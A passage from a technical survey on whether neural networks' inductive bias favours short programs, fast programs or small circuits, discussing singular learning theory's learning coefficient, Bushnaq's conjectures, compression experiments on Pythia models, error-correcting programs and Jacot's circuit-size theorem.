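C and −log₂ V(ε) can also grow at different rates as ε shrinks. In the one-weight model, halving ε adds one bit to C but only half a bit to −log₂ V(ε), because λ = 1/2. The rates differ because a small change in the weight shifts the log-probabilities in proportion to its size but raises the average loss in proportion to the square of its size. Bushnaq leaves open whether C in real networks follows a similar law, with some constant in place of λ, and whether samplers such as SGLD could estimate it.

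C also depends on which inputs are possible. If the inputs of the one-weight model ranged from −100 to 100, the limit on C would rise by 6.6 bits. If they could be arbitrarily large, no other weight would match w* everywhere, so C would be infinite and the bound useless. Bushnaq notes that excluding inputs that will never occur, such as images above a certain brightness, can tighten the bound.

### Two conjectures

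The bound alone does not connect networks with programs. It holds for any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and C might be enormous even for a function that a short program computes. Bushnaq therefore states two conjectures that would allow translation between networks and programs in both directions.

The first is that a learner using programs does almost as well as one using a network. For any weights w*,

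error of the program learner ≤ C(w*, ε) + length of a description of the architecture + Nε + a rounding term + error of w*.

The second is that a learner using a network does almost as well as one using programs. For any program p that fits within the machine's limits,

error of the network learner ≤ length of p + cost of building the machine in the network + Nε + error of p.

Building the machine takes as many bits as are needed to specify weights that make the network act as that machine. If both conjectures held, replacing programs with a network would make little more difference than replacing one programming language with another.

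Bushnaq guesses that something like the first conjecture is true, because a computer with enough time and memory can simulate any network to any precision. Troiani and Murfet have since proved a result in this direction for an unbounded machine and models that predict a sequence without separate inputs. But the same reasoning applies to polynomials, so the first conjecture mainly shows how powerful program learners are and implies little about the bias of networks.

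The claim that networks favour short programs depends on the second conjecture, which would guarantee that every short program within the limits has a large enough share of weight space. Even then, the fixed number of bits needed to build the machine could matter a great deal. If it were 50,000, the guarantee would not improve on guessing until more than 50,000 labels had arrived, because a learner that gives both labels probability ½ loses one bit per label.

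Bushnaq expects the second conjecture to fail for arbitrary architectures, because many cannot imitate a universal machine. For example, the sign of a cubic polynomial changes at most three times, so it cannot separate even whole numbers from odd ones, though a short program can. An ordinary feedforward network cannot run a loop for longer than its layers allow, which is one reason Hänni preferred circuits as the standard of comparison.

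### The problem of unused weights

Some architectures can imitate a bounded universal machine. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so it can carry out a long computation with few weights. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, can do something similar with chain of thought, writing out intermediate results and reading them back in.

Early proofs that such transformers can carry out any computation relied on hard attention, which uses only the highest-scoring positions. Real transformers use softmax attention, a weighted average over positions. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) extended the result to softmax attention for inputs made of one repeated symbol and for a somewhat wider class.

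Bushnaq originally thought that the ability to imitate the machine would be enough for the second conjecture. The plan was to use some of a transformer's weights to build the machine and the rest to store a program. A short program would leave storage weights unused, and these would serve as the free bits.

Unused weights pose a difficulty because they are still connected to the rest of the network. Suppose each bit of storage uses one ReLU neuron. The neuron's total input includes a constant called the bias, and a sufficiently negative bias makes an unused neuron output zero. Its other weights can then take almost any values, provided they are not large enough to overcome the bias, but the bias itself is constrained. If the bias had to lie in the lowest quarter of its range, specifying each unused neuron would require two bits, whereas an unused bit on the machine's input requires none.

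Bushnaq's attempts all produced a factor greater than 1 in front of the program length, because it is hard to make unused weights harmless at every possible value. With a factor of 2, for example, the guaranteed share of weight space would fall as 2^(−2ℓ) with program length ℓ, instead of the conjectured 2^(−ℓ). Shorter programs would still be guaranteed a larger share, but the network's prior could differ from the Solomonoff prior by a factor that grows exponentially with program length.

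A failed construction does not refute the conjecture, because a network may be able to compute the same function without simulating a machine. The function's share of weight space may therefore be larger than any such construction guarantees. Bushnaq allows that a cleverer construction might work, or that the architecture may need some further property that nobody has identified.

No proof or refutation of the second conjecture appears to have followed by December 2026. The closest results change some part of the question:

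- *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) shows that feeding random bits repeatedly through recurrent networks with random weights can approximate the universal distribution in the limit, even if the networks have a bounded size. This concerns the data that many rounds of random computation produce, rather than the share of one network's weight space that each program occupies.
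- Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, construct training objectives for transformers that are asymptotically optimal as measures of description length. They use a specially designed prior over weights, while Bushnaq's question is whether a uniform prior already has the right bias. Their objective favoured a simple solution that generalised well on an algorithmic task, but standard optimisers did not find it from a random start.
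- The theorem in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* concerns the weight norm, not volume.

Even a proof of the second conjecture would apply only to Bayesian learning, not to gradient descent, which can fail to find a simple solution, as it does with parity.

### A wider claim about universal induction

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue that Solomonoff induction is the right ideal for a general-purpose learner and that some evidence suggests frontier AI systems roughly approximate it.

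One proposal starts from the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that every learner needs an inductive bias. A learner cannot get its first bias from experience, because working out which bias succeeds is itself a learning problem. The proposed bias is towards accessible predictors, meaning those that a short program can produce from information already available.

To make this precise, they give the universal machine an extra tape that holds background information, such as a snapshot of the web. A short program can then fetch a published language model from the tape, so the model counts as simple even though it has billions of weights. The choice of machine also matters less, because the tape can include an interpreter for any available programming language.

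Their main theorem limits how far any other predictor can outperform Solomonoff induction with this tape. Up to a constant, its advantage is at most the information that its code contains about the data beyond what the tape provides. For example, a predictor whose code includes the results of 1,000 future coin tosses could do better by about 1,000 bits. Adding a million random bits unrelated to the data to its code wouldn't help, although a limit based only on program length would increase by about a million bits.

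The theorem describes an ideal learner with unlimited computation and would hold even if no neural network resembled that learner. The evidence connecting the theorem to real systems is separate, and Ebtekar and colleagues call it preliminary.

As part of that evidence, Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that in wide feedforward networks, functions that much narrower networks can also compute occupy disproportionately large regions of weight space. A random search for weights that fit the data is therefore more likely to find one of these functions. This result supports a bias towards small circuits more directly than one towards short programs, because small feedforward networks can directly encode small circuits. Ebtekar and colleagues also cite Jacot's theorem about weight norm and circuit size, but say it is not yet clear whether practical training minimises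 that norm.

Ebtekar and colleagues also point to in-context learning, where a language model picks up a pattern from its input text without changing its weights. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a network to approximate Solomonoff induction in this way, using sequences that random programs produced within a time limit. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that this synthetic data cannot fully explain good performance on new inputs, because a network could fit the data and behave arbitrarily elsewhere. But data from random programs already reflects a preference for short programs, so the experiment cannot isolate the bias the network had before training. They call for research on that earlier bias.

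*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) presents evidence against the wider claim. The test uses 177,591 small programs, which produce only 3,945 distinct sequences over 40 symbols. A Bayesian mixture that weights these programs by length is a computable stand-in for Solomonoff induction. The other extreme is KT, a predictor that tracks only how often each symbol has occurred.

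A neural network trained on samples from the same programs did 112.4 bits worse than KT and was still losing 5.1 bits per step. To lose that much, it must have typically given the correct symbol a probability of about 1 in 34 or less, so it was confidently wrong. It clearly failed to approximate the mixture, even with training data from the right source. However, this result shows what one training procedure produced and does not measure the network's prior over functions.

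Ebtekar and colleagues say it is not yet known whether the bias in weight space extends to all short programs, or what the consequences would be for practical training. Bushnaq's second conjecture says roughly that it does extend to them. Ebtekar and colleagues also do not analyze the trade-off between computing time and the amount of data. Their theorem therefore gives no reason to think that real networks are closer to the Solomonoff prior than to a speed prior, and the weight-space results they cite concern circuits rather than programs.

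## Does the learning coefficient measure program length, running time or something else?

The learning coefficient λ determines which of several equally accurate solutions Bayesian learning comes to favour, so it matters what λ measures. Three results connect λ with descriptions or programs. Two show that λ sets the number of bits needed to specify a network's weights to someone who already knows the architecture. The third shows that, on an unreliable machine, λ is also lower for programs that can correct errors as they run. None of the three includes an explicit penalty for running time.

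### A program that samples weights

Some programs that count towards the Solomonoff prior M(z) follow a fixed rule, while others use part of their input tape as random bits. Troiani and Murfet construct a program of the second kind that simulates a Bayesian model. It samples weights from the model's prior, then samples data from the model's predictions with those weights.

If the random bits are fair coin tosses, the probability that such a program prints z is the probability the model gives to z, averaged over all weight settings. This average is called the Bayesian evidence, Zₙ, and −log Zₙ is the free energy. A program of length ℓ that did this perfectly would therefore contribute 2^(−ℓ) × Zₙ to M(z).

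No program can do it perfectly, because a weight is a real number with infinitely many digits. Stopping after a fixed number of digits does not work either, since a small error in the weights affects every example and the total error grows without limit. The program also cannot depend on the number of examples, n, or its length would change with n. Troiani and Murfet solve this by drawing the digits gradually:

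1. The program starts with the whole box of possible weight settings as its current cell.
2. Before it writes example t, it halves the cell along every axis and picks one of the pieces at random, in proportion to the prior probability of each piece. It repeats this until the log-probability of any outcome at the centre of the cell is within 1/t² of its value everywhere else in the cell.
3. It draws example t from the model's predictions at the centre of the cell, keeps the cell and moves on to the next example.

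Their example is a model with two weights between 0 and 1 that outputs the bit 1 with probability (4 + w₁ + w₂)/16. The program draws the first bit using the centre of the square of possible weights, where this probability is 5/16. It picks one of four quadrants before the second bit and one of 64 small squares by the third, and it can reuse that small square for the fourth. By the thousandth bit, it has halved each axis 19 times.

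Each cell contains all the later ones, so the weight setting the program converges to lies in every cell. Using the cells' centres instead of that setting changes the log-probability of the data by at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is at most π²/6 (about 1.64). The probability that the program prints the data is therefore within a factor of e^(π²/6), about 5.2, of Zₙ, however many examples there are.

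Since this program is one of those in the Solomonoff sum,

−log M(data) ≤ −log Zₙ + ℓ log 2 + π²/6.

This holds for any data. If the examples come independently from one distribution and Watanabe's conditions hold, the free energy formula gives

−log M(data) ≤ n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term.

The bounded term includes ℓ, the length of a program that specifies the architecture, the prior and the sampling procedure. The proof requires that the weights have a finite range, that predictions change at a limited rate as the weights change, and that every outcome has a probability of at least some fixed positive number.

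With n examples, the near-optimal weights have roughly n^(−λ) of the prior probability, so reaching them by coin tosses takes about λ log₂ n bits, which is the λ log n term. If λ = 5 and there are a million examples, that is about 100 bits. In this sense λ measures a description length, but only that of the weights. The length of the program that turns weights into predictions is included in ℓ.

### Why the inequality runs one way

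Troiani and Murfet's theorem guarantees that Solomonoff induction predicts at least as well as the network, up to a constant, but not that the network predicts nearly as well as Solomonoff induction.

Suppose the model is a single coin whose probability of heads can be anything from 1/4 to 3/4, and the data are the first 10,000 binary digits of π. The model loses about one bit per digit, or about 10,000 bits in total. Solomonoff induction loses no more than the length of a program that calculates π, perhaps 1,000 bits. The inequality holds easily, even though the model's prior is very different from the Solomonoff prior.

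Like Bushnaq's first conjecture, the theorem also covers polynomials, so it cannot show that neural networks favour short programs. Showing this would require an inequality in the other direction, like the one in his second conjecture.

The coin model also shows that λ differs from Kolmogorov complexity. If the coin is fair, λ = 1/2, and after a million tosses the model has used about 10 bits to locate the weight. This number keeps growing because a smooth prior gives zero probability to a weight of exactly 1/2. A program can specify 1/2 in a fixed number of bits, so M avoids this growth. If the true probability were instead a number between 1/4 and 3/4 that no program can compute, λ would still be 1/2, because it depends on how precisely the data can locate the weight, not on whether the weight has a short description.

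Running time does not appear in the bound because the Solomonoff prior ignores it. The same argument with the speed prior would add the logarithm of the sampling program's running time to the bound. For example, if every run took about n² steps to write n examples, the extra term would be about 2 log n. An ordinary feedforward network performs the same operations whatever its weights are, so this term would be roughly the same for every solution and would not favour one over another.

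### Sending the weights as a message

Troiani and Murfet took the idea for their program from a data compression method in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025). A sender wants to transmit n examples to a receiver who knows the network's architecture. The sender first describes a weight setting to limited precision, then sends the examples in a code that uses short codewords for outcomes that are probable under those weights. This is called a two-part code, and its redundancy is how many more bits it uses than a code based on the true distribution.

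To describe the weights, both sides draw up the same finite list of distributions, chosen so that every distribution the network can produce is within ε of one on the list. The codeword for a listed distribution has length

log (total volume of weight space / volume of weights within ε of that distribution),

so distributions with more volume get shorter codewords.

A smaller ε makes the description of the weights longer but the code for the examples more efficient. The best choice is proportional to 1/n, because n examples cannot reveal finer differences. With that choice, the volume formula gives a redundancy of

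λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term.

With a million examples, the leading term is about 2,000 bits for a regular model with 200 weights and about 100 bits for a singular model with the same number of weights and λ = 5.

This result makes λ a measure of description length in a stricter sense than the sampling program does, because an actual code achieves that length. However, the code assigns short codewords to whichever functions the architecture gives a large volume, including any that have no short program. The theorem therefore shows how to turn a network's bias into a code, but not that the bias agrees with the Solomonoff prior.

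The theorem assumes independent examples, a finite set of outcomes and a network that can reproduce the true distribution exactly. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language, where each word depends on those before it. They suggest treating each full chunk of text as one example for pretraining.

### Compressing trained language models

Urdshals and colleagues also tested whether the local learning coefficient (LLC) tracks how far people can compress real networks. One common method is quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values. By comparing the volume of a rounding cell with the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the original, they estimate that a network with d weights needs about

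(λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

bits per weight. They present this argument as less formal than their theorem, and a small example shows why. Suppose there are two weights between −1 and 1, the loss is w₁², and w₂ has no effect. Then λ = 1/2, and for ε = 2^(−16) the formula gives 4 bits per weight. But w₁ has to be within 2^(−8) of its best value, which takes about 8 bits on an evenly spaced grid, and a grid with the same spacing on both axes spends another 8 on w₂. A cell can thus have a small enough volume and still extend beyond the low-loss region. Uniform rounding cannot take full advantage of a degenerate direction.

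The experiments used Pythia, a family of public language models trained on the same text in the same order. The models had 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and the researchers used copies of each saved between training steps 2,000 and 90,000. For each copy, they found the smallest number of rounding values that kept the increase in loss to 0.5 or less, and estimated the LLC with a variant of SGLD that adapts its step sizes.

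Copies with a higher LLC generally needed more rounding values. Over the ranges of training that Urdshals and colleagues selected for the fits, a straight line accounted for at least 98% of the variation within each model. They then tried other ways of compressing or disturbing the weights:

| Method | Measure | Relation to the LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding, with the range of values chosen to minimise loss | Fewest values needed | Rose with the LLC, with close straight-line fits |
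| Rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | Fewest values needed | Rose, with poorer fits |
| Replacing some weight matrices with products of smaller ones | Smallest share of parameters needed | Mostly rose, but levelled off late in training for the largest model |
| Random noise in proportion to each weight | Most noise tolerated | Mostly fell, as expected |
| Random noise of the same size for all weights | Most noise tolerated | No simple relation |
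| Removing randomly chosen attention heads and retraining | Increase in loss | Too irregular to compare |

Training time could explain much of the impressive agreement for rounding. The LLC rose with training in most of the models, and plotting the number of rounding values against the training step gives curves much like those against the LLC. Any other quantity that grows steadily during training would also correlate with compressibility. A stronger test would compare networks with the same loss and amount of training but different LLCs.

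The estimates also cannot be correct as absolute values of λ if the formula for bits per weight is even roughly right. They were in the hundreds for models with millions or billions of weights. For an LLC of 500, a billion weights and ε = 0.5, the formula gives 0.0000005 bits per weight, far fewer than any usable rounding scheme uses. An ε of 0.5 is also large for a formula that holds only as ε shrinks. Urdshals and colleagues list unrealistic values among the problems with current estimates. The experiment therefore supports using the LLC to rank copies of one model by how compressible they are.

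The Pythia experiment does not test whether training penalizes running time, because every checkpoint of a given Pythia model performs the same number of operations per token. Rounding the weights does not change that number.

### Programs that misread their own code

Before either of these results, Murfet (2024) warned against equating λ with description length. His argument, posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2024 as *Simple versus Short*, is about programs for a universal machine instead of neural networks. Murfet and Troiani (2025) later developed it into a full theory in *Programs as Singularities*.

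Programs are normally discrete, so a program has no volume of similar programs around it and λ is undefined. Murfet makes programs continuous by giving the universal machine some probability of getting a different symbol each time it looks up a symbol of the program's code, independently of other lookups. These probabilities act as the weights. An ordinary program is the point where they are all zero, and λ measures how quickly the output deteriorates as they increase.

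The effect appears even in a program with only one symbol that can be misread, with probability δ. Near a correct program, the excess loss is within constant factors of the square of the probability of a wrong output. Murfet and Troiani obtain this by assuming slight noise in the true outputs, so that no outcome has probability zero. If the program reads the symbol once and a misreading always makes the output wrong, the excess loss is about δ². Keeping it below ε requires δ below about √ε, so λ = 1/2.

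Now suppose the program runs its calculation three times and outputs the majority answer. One misreading no longer matters. The output is wrong only if at least two of the three runs fail, which has probability

3δ²(1 − δ) + δ³ = 3δ² − 2δ³.

For small δ, the loss is about 9δ⁴, so it stays below ε as long as δ is below a constant multiple of ε^(1/4), which gives λ = 1/4. In the table, the loss is taken to be exactly the square of the probability of a wrong output.

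| Tolerance ε | Largest δ allowed with one run | Largest δ allowed with three runs and a vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.059 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.018 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0058 |

Murfet's post proves that if a program tolerates any s misreadings of a symbol, λ for that symbol is at most 1/(s + 2), which is 1/3 here. Murfet and Troiani tighten the bound to 1/(2(s + 1)), which gives 1/4, the exact value of λ.

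The effect becomes very large with more symbols. Suppose a program has 100 symbols, reads each once per run, and fails if it misreads any of them. With one run, every misreading probability must be below about √ε, so the allowed volume shrinks as ε^50 and λ = 50. With three runs and a vote, the volume shrinks as ε^25 and λ = 25. After a million examples, Bayesian learning therefore favours the voting program by about n^25, or 10^150 to 1, apart from constant factors. The speed prior would instead divide the voting program's weight by about three for its longer running time. Both the speed prior and the Solomonoff prior would penalise the extra code for the vote.

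This calculation assumes that the machine never misreads the voting code. If it can misread the code, each symbol may add as much as 1/2 to λ. Sixty such symbols could add 30, which is more than the 25 that voting saves. Some errors also cannot be corrected, because a misreading in the last step can change the output and there is no later step to repair it.

Murfet and Troiani's theorem therefore allows only a chosen set of d misreadings. If a program still gives the right output when any C or fewer of these misreadings occur, then λ for this restricted problem is at most d/(2(C + 1)). They do not claim that adding error correction to a program lowers λ when every part of the code can be misread.

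### A small machine in detail

Murfet and Troiani work through a program that decides whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. It starts in a "reject" state, moves right past each B, and switches permanently to "accept" when it reads an A. They run it for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters. Its instructions can be misread in 30 ways.

Of the 30 kinds of misreading, 24 never change the answer if only one misreading happens during a run. For the problem restricted to those 24, the theorem then shows that λ is at most 24/4 = 6. Without any error correction, the general bound would be 12.

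Most of these misreadings are harmless because the instruction doesn't affect the result. For instance, the machine never starts on a blank square, so what it would write there in its first step doesn't matter. This is much closer to the free bits of a short program than to a deliberate vote. But the instructions are not completely free, because two misreadings that are harmless separately can together make the machine reject the string A.

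Two of the six remaining kinds can each make the answer wrong for three of the six strings. One makes the machine switch back to "reject" when it reads an A after it has accepted, and the other makes it accept when it reads a B. To second order, the loss rises in only four of the 30 directions. This count does not determine λ, partly because moving along some of the flat directions would require a negative probability of misreading.

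The arrangement of a program also affects the shape of the loss. If a program sorts its inputs into two groups and handles each group with separate instructions, an error in one set of instructions cannot affect inputs from the other group. Murfet and Troiani show that the second-order interaction between the two sets is then zero.

They conclude that Bayesian learning can favour one program over another even when both compute the same function. This is sound in principle, since λ depends on how errors spread through a calculation as well as on its result. But they do not calculate the full λ for two such programs, and they describe λ as only a starting point because smaller terms in the free energy may be important for programs. The argument also does not automatically transfer to neural networks, where changing a weight need not act like misreading a symbol. Murfet says it is unknown whether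 network training favours error correction at run time. He suggests studying backup heads, which are attention heads in language models that take over when another head stops working.

### Length, running time and robustness compared

In Murfet and Troiani's theory, as on Bushnaq's bounded machine, every program runs for a fixed number of steps. A program that has not reached the right answer by then counts as wrong, but finishing earlier gives no advantage. All programs in the theory also have instruction tables of the same size, so one program is shorter than another only in the sense that it leaves more of its table unused.

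Running time can still affect the constant in the volume formula. Suppose a program reads a symbol 1,000 times in a loop, with a small probability δ of misreading it each time, and any misreading spoils the answer. The probability of failure is about 1,000δ and the loss is about 1,000,000δ². The exponent is unchanged, so λ is still 1/2, but the largest allowed δ is 1,000 times smaller than for a single reading. Specifying δ therefore takes about 10 more bits. If the loop contains 20 such symbols, the total increase is about 200 bits, whereas the speed prior's running-time penalty for the whole program is about 10 bits.

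The table compares these effects for programs written in binary symbols, where every symbol is essential to the answer. The figures for λ assume a million examples.

| Change to the program | Solomonoff prior | Speed prior | Bayesian learning with misreadings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten more symbols, each read once | Costs 10 bits | Costs 10 bits, plus a little for time | λ rises by 5, which costs about 100 bits |
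| A loop of 20 symbols runs 1,000 times instead of once | Costs only the bits needed to set the count | Costs about 10 bits more than that | λ is unchanged for the loop, but the constant costs about 200 bits |
| A calculation with 20 symbols runs three times, with a vote that the machine cannot misread | Costs the length of the voting code | Costs about 1.6 bits more than that | λ falls from 10 to 5, which saves about 100 bits |

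λ therefore increases with the number of essential symbols, as a measure of length should, but it ignores plain repetition and can reward a program for spending extra time on checking its work. The penalty for repetition is in the constant, which does not grow with the number of examples and which a comparison based on λ alone leaves out.

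## Why do some argue that a feedforward network penalises computation as well as length?

Each layer of an ordinary feedforward network has its own weights, so a calculation that happens ten times in succession needs ten sets of weights. Random weights are less likely to meet ten sets of requirements than one. A long computation should therefore occupy a smaller region of weight space than a short one, even if equally short programs describe both. On Murfet and Troiani's unreliable machine, repeating a calculation does not change λ, because the machine rereads the same code.

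In this argument, the penalty comes from the number of weights that a function constrains, not from any difference in how fast the network runs.

### Unrolling a loop

A map that turns a block of bits into another block of the same length, such as one round of a cipher, can be applied t times by feeding each output back in. A program that does this stores the map once and adds a counter, so its length grows by about log₂ t bits. Its running time grows in proportion to t, for which the speed prior adds a penalty of another log₂ t bits. A circuit cannot go back to an earlier gate, so the loop has to be unrolled into t copies of the map. If one copy takes 1,000 gates, the whole circuit takes 1,000t.

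Suppose the circuit prior penalises a circuit by the number of bits needed to list all its gates. Specifying which two of the previous 1,000 gates feed into a given gate takes about 20 bits, so each application, which uses 1,000 gates, adds about 20,000 bits.

| Applications, t | Extra cost, Solomonoff prior | Extra cost, speed prior | Gates after unrolling | Extra cost, circuit prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
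| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 bits | 7 bits | 10,000 | 180,000 bits |
| 1,000 | 10 bits | 20 bits | 1 million | 20 million bits |
| 1,000,000 | 20 bits | 40 bits | 1 billion | 20 billion bits |

Going from 1,000 applications to 2,000 divides the weight by 4 under the speed prior and by 2 to the power of 20 million under this circuit prior. If feedforward networks penalise computation as steeply as this circuit prior does, the speed prior is a poor description of them too.

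The table is accurate only if no circuit is much smaller than the unrolled one, but sometimes a much smaller circuit exists. For example, if the map rotates a list by one place, a thousand rotations amount to a single rotation by some other distance. Small inputs also limit the size of the circuit needed. Any function from seven bits to one can be computed by a circuit of fewer than 400 gates that selects the answer from a stored list of 128, so no loop over seven bits needs a large circuit.

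*PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks* (Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne, 2022) measures the gap for larger inputs by the number of training examples. It compares two ideal learners, one that chooses the shortest program fitting the data and one that chooses the shortest circuit. The results for circuits also hold for neural networks that never repeat a weight, because the description lengths of circuits and such networks are proportional.

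If programs have no time limit, then for some functions of n bits the circuit learner needs more examples than the program learner, by a factor that grows at least as fast as 2ⁿ/n. If programs must finish within about n^c steps, the factor can still grow almost in proportion to n. The largest factor this method can be used to prove in that case is roughly n^c log² n, because a circuit can simulate T steps of a program with only about T log T gates.

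Pinon and colleagues left open whether the gain for fast programs ever grows faster than n, and linked the question to unsolved problems in circuit complexity. Unrolling a program shows how large a circuit is sufficient, but proving that a function with a fast program has no smaller circuit is much harder. The size of the penalty is therefore uncertain for the kind of computation that networks can do.

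### How extra weights affect λ

In singular learning theory, each weight that the data determine independently adds 1/2 to λ. If every gate in the example used three such weights, each application of the map would add 3,000 weights and raise λ by 1,500. With a million training examples, that adds a penalty of about 30,000 bits, the same order of magnitude as the number of bits needed to list the gates. A network that applied one set of weights t times would incur this penalty only once.

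Bushnaq made the same distinction in an early sketch of his argument. He suggested that λ should relate to something like circuit complexity in an ordinary feedforward network, and to something closer to K in a recurrent network or a transformer that reads back its own output. He did not prove this. He says the sketch contains many mistakes, and he has since replaced it with a version that has no result about circuits.

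This penalty depends on the architecture as well as on singular learning theory. Watanabe's formula applies equally to looped networks, unrolled networks and polynomials, and has no term for gates or time. In the example, λ rises with each application because the architecture gives each layer separate weights, and the formula converts that rise into bits.

λ can be low even when large circuits are heavily penalised, because the penalty for a gate may not appear in λ. Suppose each neuron outputs exactly 0 or 1 and acts as the right gate over a whole region of its weight space, as the AND neuron did. The loss then stays at its minimum throughout that region, so λ = 0. If the region is a thousandth of the neuron's weight space, 1,000 such gates still carry a penalty of about 10,000 bits, but this penalty is in the constant c of the volume formula.

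### Shared weights and duplicate neurons

Many feedforward networks reuse weights within a layer but not across layers. A convolutional network applies the same filter at every place in an image, and a transformer applies the same layer to every word of a text. If a transformer layer applies a 1,000-gate map to 1,000 words at once, the equivalent circuit has a million gates, but the network uses only one set of weights. Applying the map ten times in succession takes ten layers, each with its own set of weights.

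A transformer therefore penalises repetition in sequence but hardly penalises repetition across positions, whereas a circuit prior that lists every gate penalises both. Pinon and colleagues exclude convolutional and recurrent networks from their definition. For transformers, which include most current language models, the total number of gates is the wrong measure even within a single pass.

Duplicate neurons cause a different mismatch between λ and circuit size. Suppose r identical hidden neurons feed one output, their input weights are fixed, and their output weights only have to add up to 1. The loss is then (v₁ + … + v_r − 1)², which constrains only the sum of the output weights, so λ = 1/2 whether r is 1 or 1,000. A circuit prior would penalise all 1,000 neurons.

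If each neuron also has k adjustable input weights, all of which matter, a single neuron has λ = (k + 1)/2. Small errors in one copy can then cancel errors in another to first order, and each further copy adds at most k/4 to λ. For k = 10, the first neuron contributes 5.5 and each duplicate at most 2.5. Duplication still increases λ, but by less than a count of gates implies.

Training may also reduce the number of neurons that do distinct work. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) derives an "effective width collapse" for stochastic gradient descent with added noise, in which a wide network behaves like one with few neurons. As the noise shrinks, the network settles on a function made of flat pieces, however strong the penalty on large weights. This result shows a bias towards small size in one kind of training and does not cover long chains of computation.

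### The case for a circuit prior

Hänni, who argued in the 2024 discussion for comparing networks with circuits, also thinks it plausible that some circuit prior is philosophically or physically more correct than a prior over programs. He is less sure of this than he is that networks resemble circuits.

*A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory* (2023) adds the practical reason that a computer can evaluate any circuit in time proportional to its number of gates, so circuits have no equivalent of a program that never halts. The paper argues that a bias towards small circuits suits learning a Boolean function from some of its values.

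None of this shows that networks have such a prior. In *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes*, Hänni identifies two missing steps. One is to show that choosing uniformly among all circuits up to some size acts like a preference for small circuits. The other is to connect random weights in a real network to a uniform choice of circuits.

Part of the missing step about uniform choice is easy to show in a simple set-up. A circuit is a list of S gates, each with a randomly chosen operation (AND, OR or NOT) and two randomly chosen earlier inputs or gates to read from. One gate, also chosen at random, is the output. Suppose a function of 28 bits needs 100 gates. If the first 100 gates on the list are the right ones and the output is gate 100, the other gates can be anything, like the free bits of a short program. Each required gate takes at most 15.6 bits to specify,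 so at least about 2^(−1,560)/S of the circuits compute the function. With a million gates on the list, dividing by S adds only 20 bits.

This guarantees a minimum share for functions with small circuits. It does not rule out a comparable share for some function that has no small circuit but is computed by an enormous number of large ones. Hänni suspects that the correspondence could hold only up to some limit on circuit size, or depend on exactly how circuits are described.

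Hänni also gives a likely counterexample to the claim that every feedforward network has a circuit prior. When the layers become infinitely wide under a certain kind of initialisation, Bayesian learning of Boolean functions appears to reduce to fitting a weighted sum of fixed features, each of which is the parity of some subset of the inputs. Hänni compares this to fitting a polynomial and thinks it generalises much worse than a circuit prior would. He speculates that such networks fail because they do not learn intermediate results, which later gates in a circuit build on. He describes the calculations as loose and warns against relying on them.

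### Size, depth and delay

The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. If all gates at the same depth work simultaneously, depth determines how long the circuit takes to produce its answer, so a penalty on circuit size is different from a penalty on delay.

A circuit that checks whether 1,024 bits are all 1 needs 1,023 two-input AND gates. Its depth is 1,023 if the gates are arranged in a chain and 10 if they are arranged in a tree. A circuit prior that counts gates gives both arrangements the same weight. A speed prior on a machine that performs one operation at a time gives them roughly the same weight, because the machine performs 1,023 operations either way. A prior that penalised depth would give the tree more weight.

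A larger circuit can also be faster if it has fewer layers. A circuit with a million gates in 10 layers finishes sooner than one with 10,000 gates in 1,000 layers, but a circuit prior gives much more weight to the second because it has fewer gates. Evidence that networks tend to learn shallow computations is therefore not automatically evidence for a circuit prior.

A fixed number of layers imposes a hard limit on depth. If a function needs 1,000 layers, a 24-layer network cannot compute it exactly with any weights, so its prior probability is zero. The limit does not penalise functions that fit within it, much as Bushnaq's bounded machine does not penalise slow programs that finish within its time limit. A graded penalty would lower the probability further with each additional layer. The unrolling argument supports a graded penalty on gates, and on depth only to the extent that deeper computations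 use more gates.

In a network without residual connections, computing the answer in the early layers may not even help. If the answer is ready after layer 3 of 24, the other 21 layers still need weights that preserve it. A residual network makes this easier because each layer adds its output to its input, so a layer that outputs zero leaves the answer unchanged.

### Jacot's theorem on weights and circuit size

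*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) gives the most direct mathematical link between weights and circuit size. For residual networks of ReLU neurons, it defines a measure R, based on the size of the weights rather than the volume around them, and relates R to the size of the smallest binary circuit that approximates the same function.

In its simplest form, R is the sum, over all weights, of each weight's size multiplied by how strongly the output responds to that weight. If we delete connections at random, keeping those that contribute more to R with higher probability and enlarging the remaining ones to compensate, then to a first approximation about R²/ε² connections are enough to keep the error near ε. With R = 10 and an error of 0.1, this is 10,000 connections, whether the network started with a million or a billion. A small circuit can then imitate the pruned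 network. The actual proof uses a more complicated R that also controls how errors grow in later layers.

Approximating a function more accurately requires a larger circuit, and Jacot classifies functions by how fast the required size grows as the error ε shrinks. If the size grows as ε^(−γ), he requires γ to be above 2. He calls this regime "harder than Monte Carlo" because averaging random samples takes about ε^(−2) samples to reach an error of ε. In this regime, averaging several functions that small circuits can approximate gives a function that needs a circuit of about the same size. He interprets the measured error rates of language models as implying a γ far above 2.

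Apart from arbitrarily small changes to the exponents, the theorem has two parts for any ω above 1:

- If circuits of about ε^(−ω) gates approximate a function to within ε, then so do residual networks with R of about ε^(1−ω).
- If residual networks with R of about ε^(1−ω) approximate a function to within ε, then so do circuits of about ε^(−2ω) gates.

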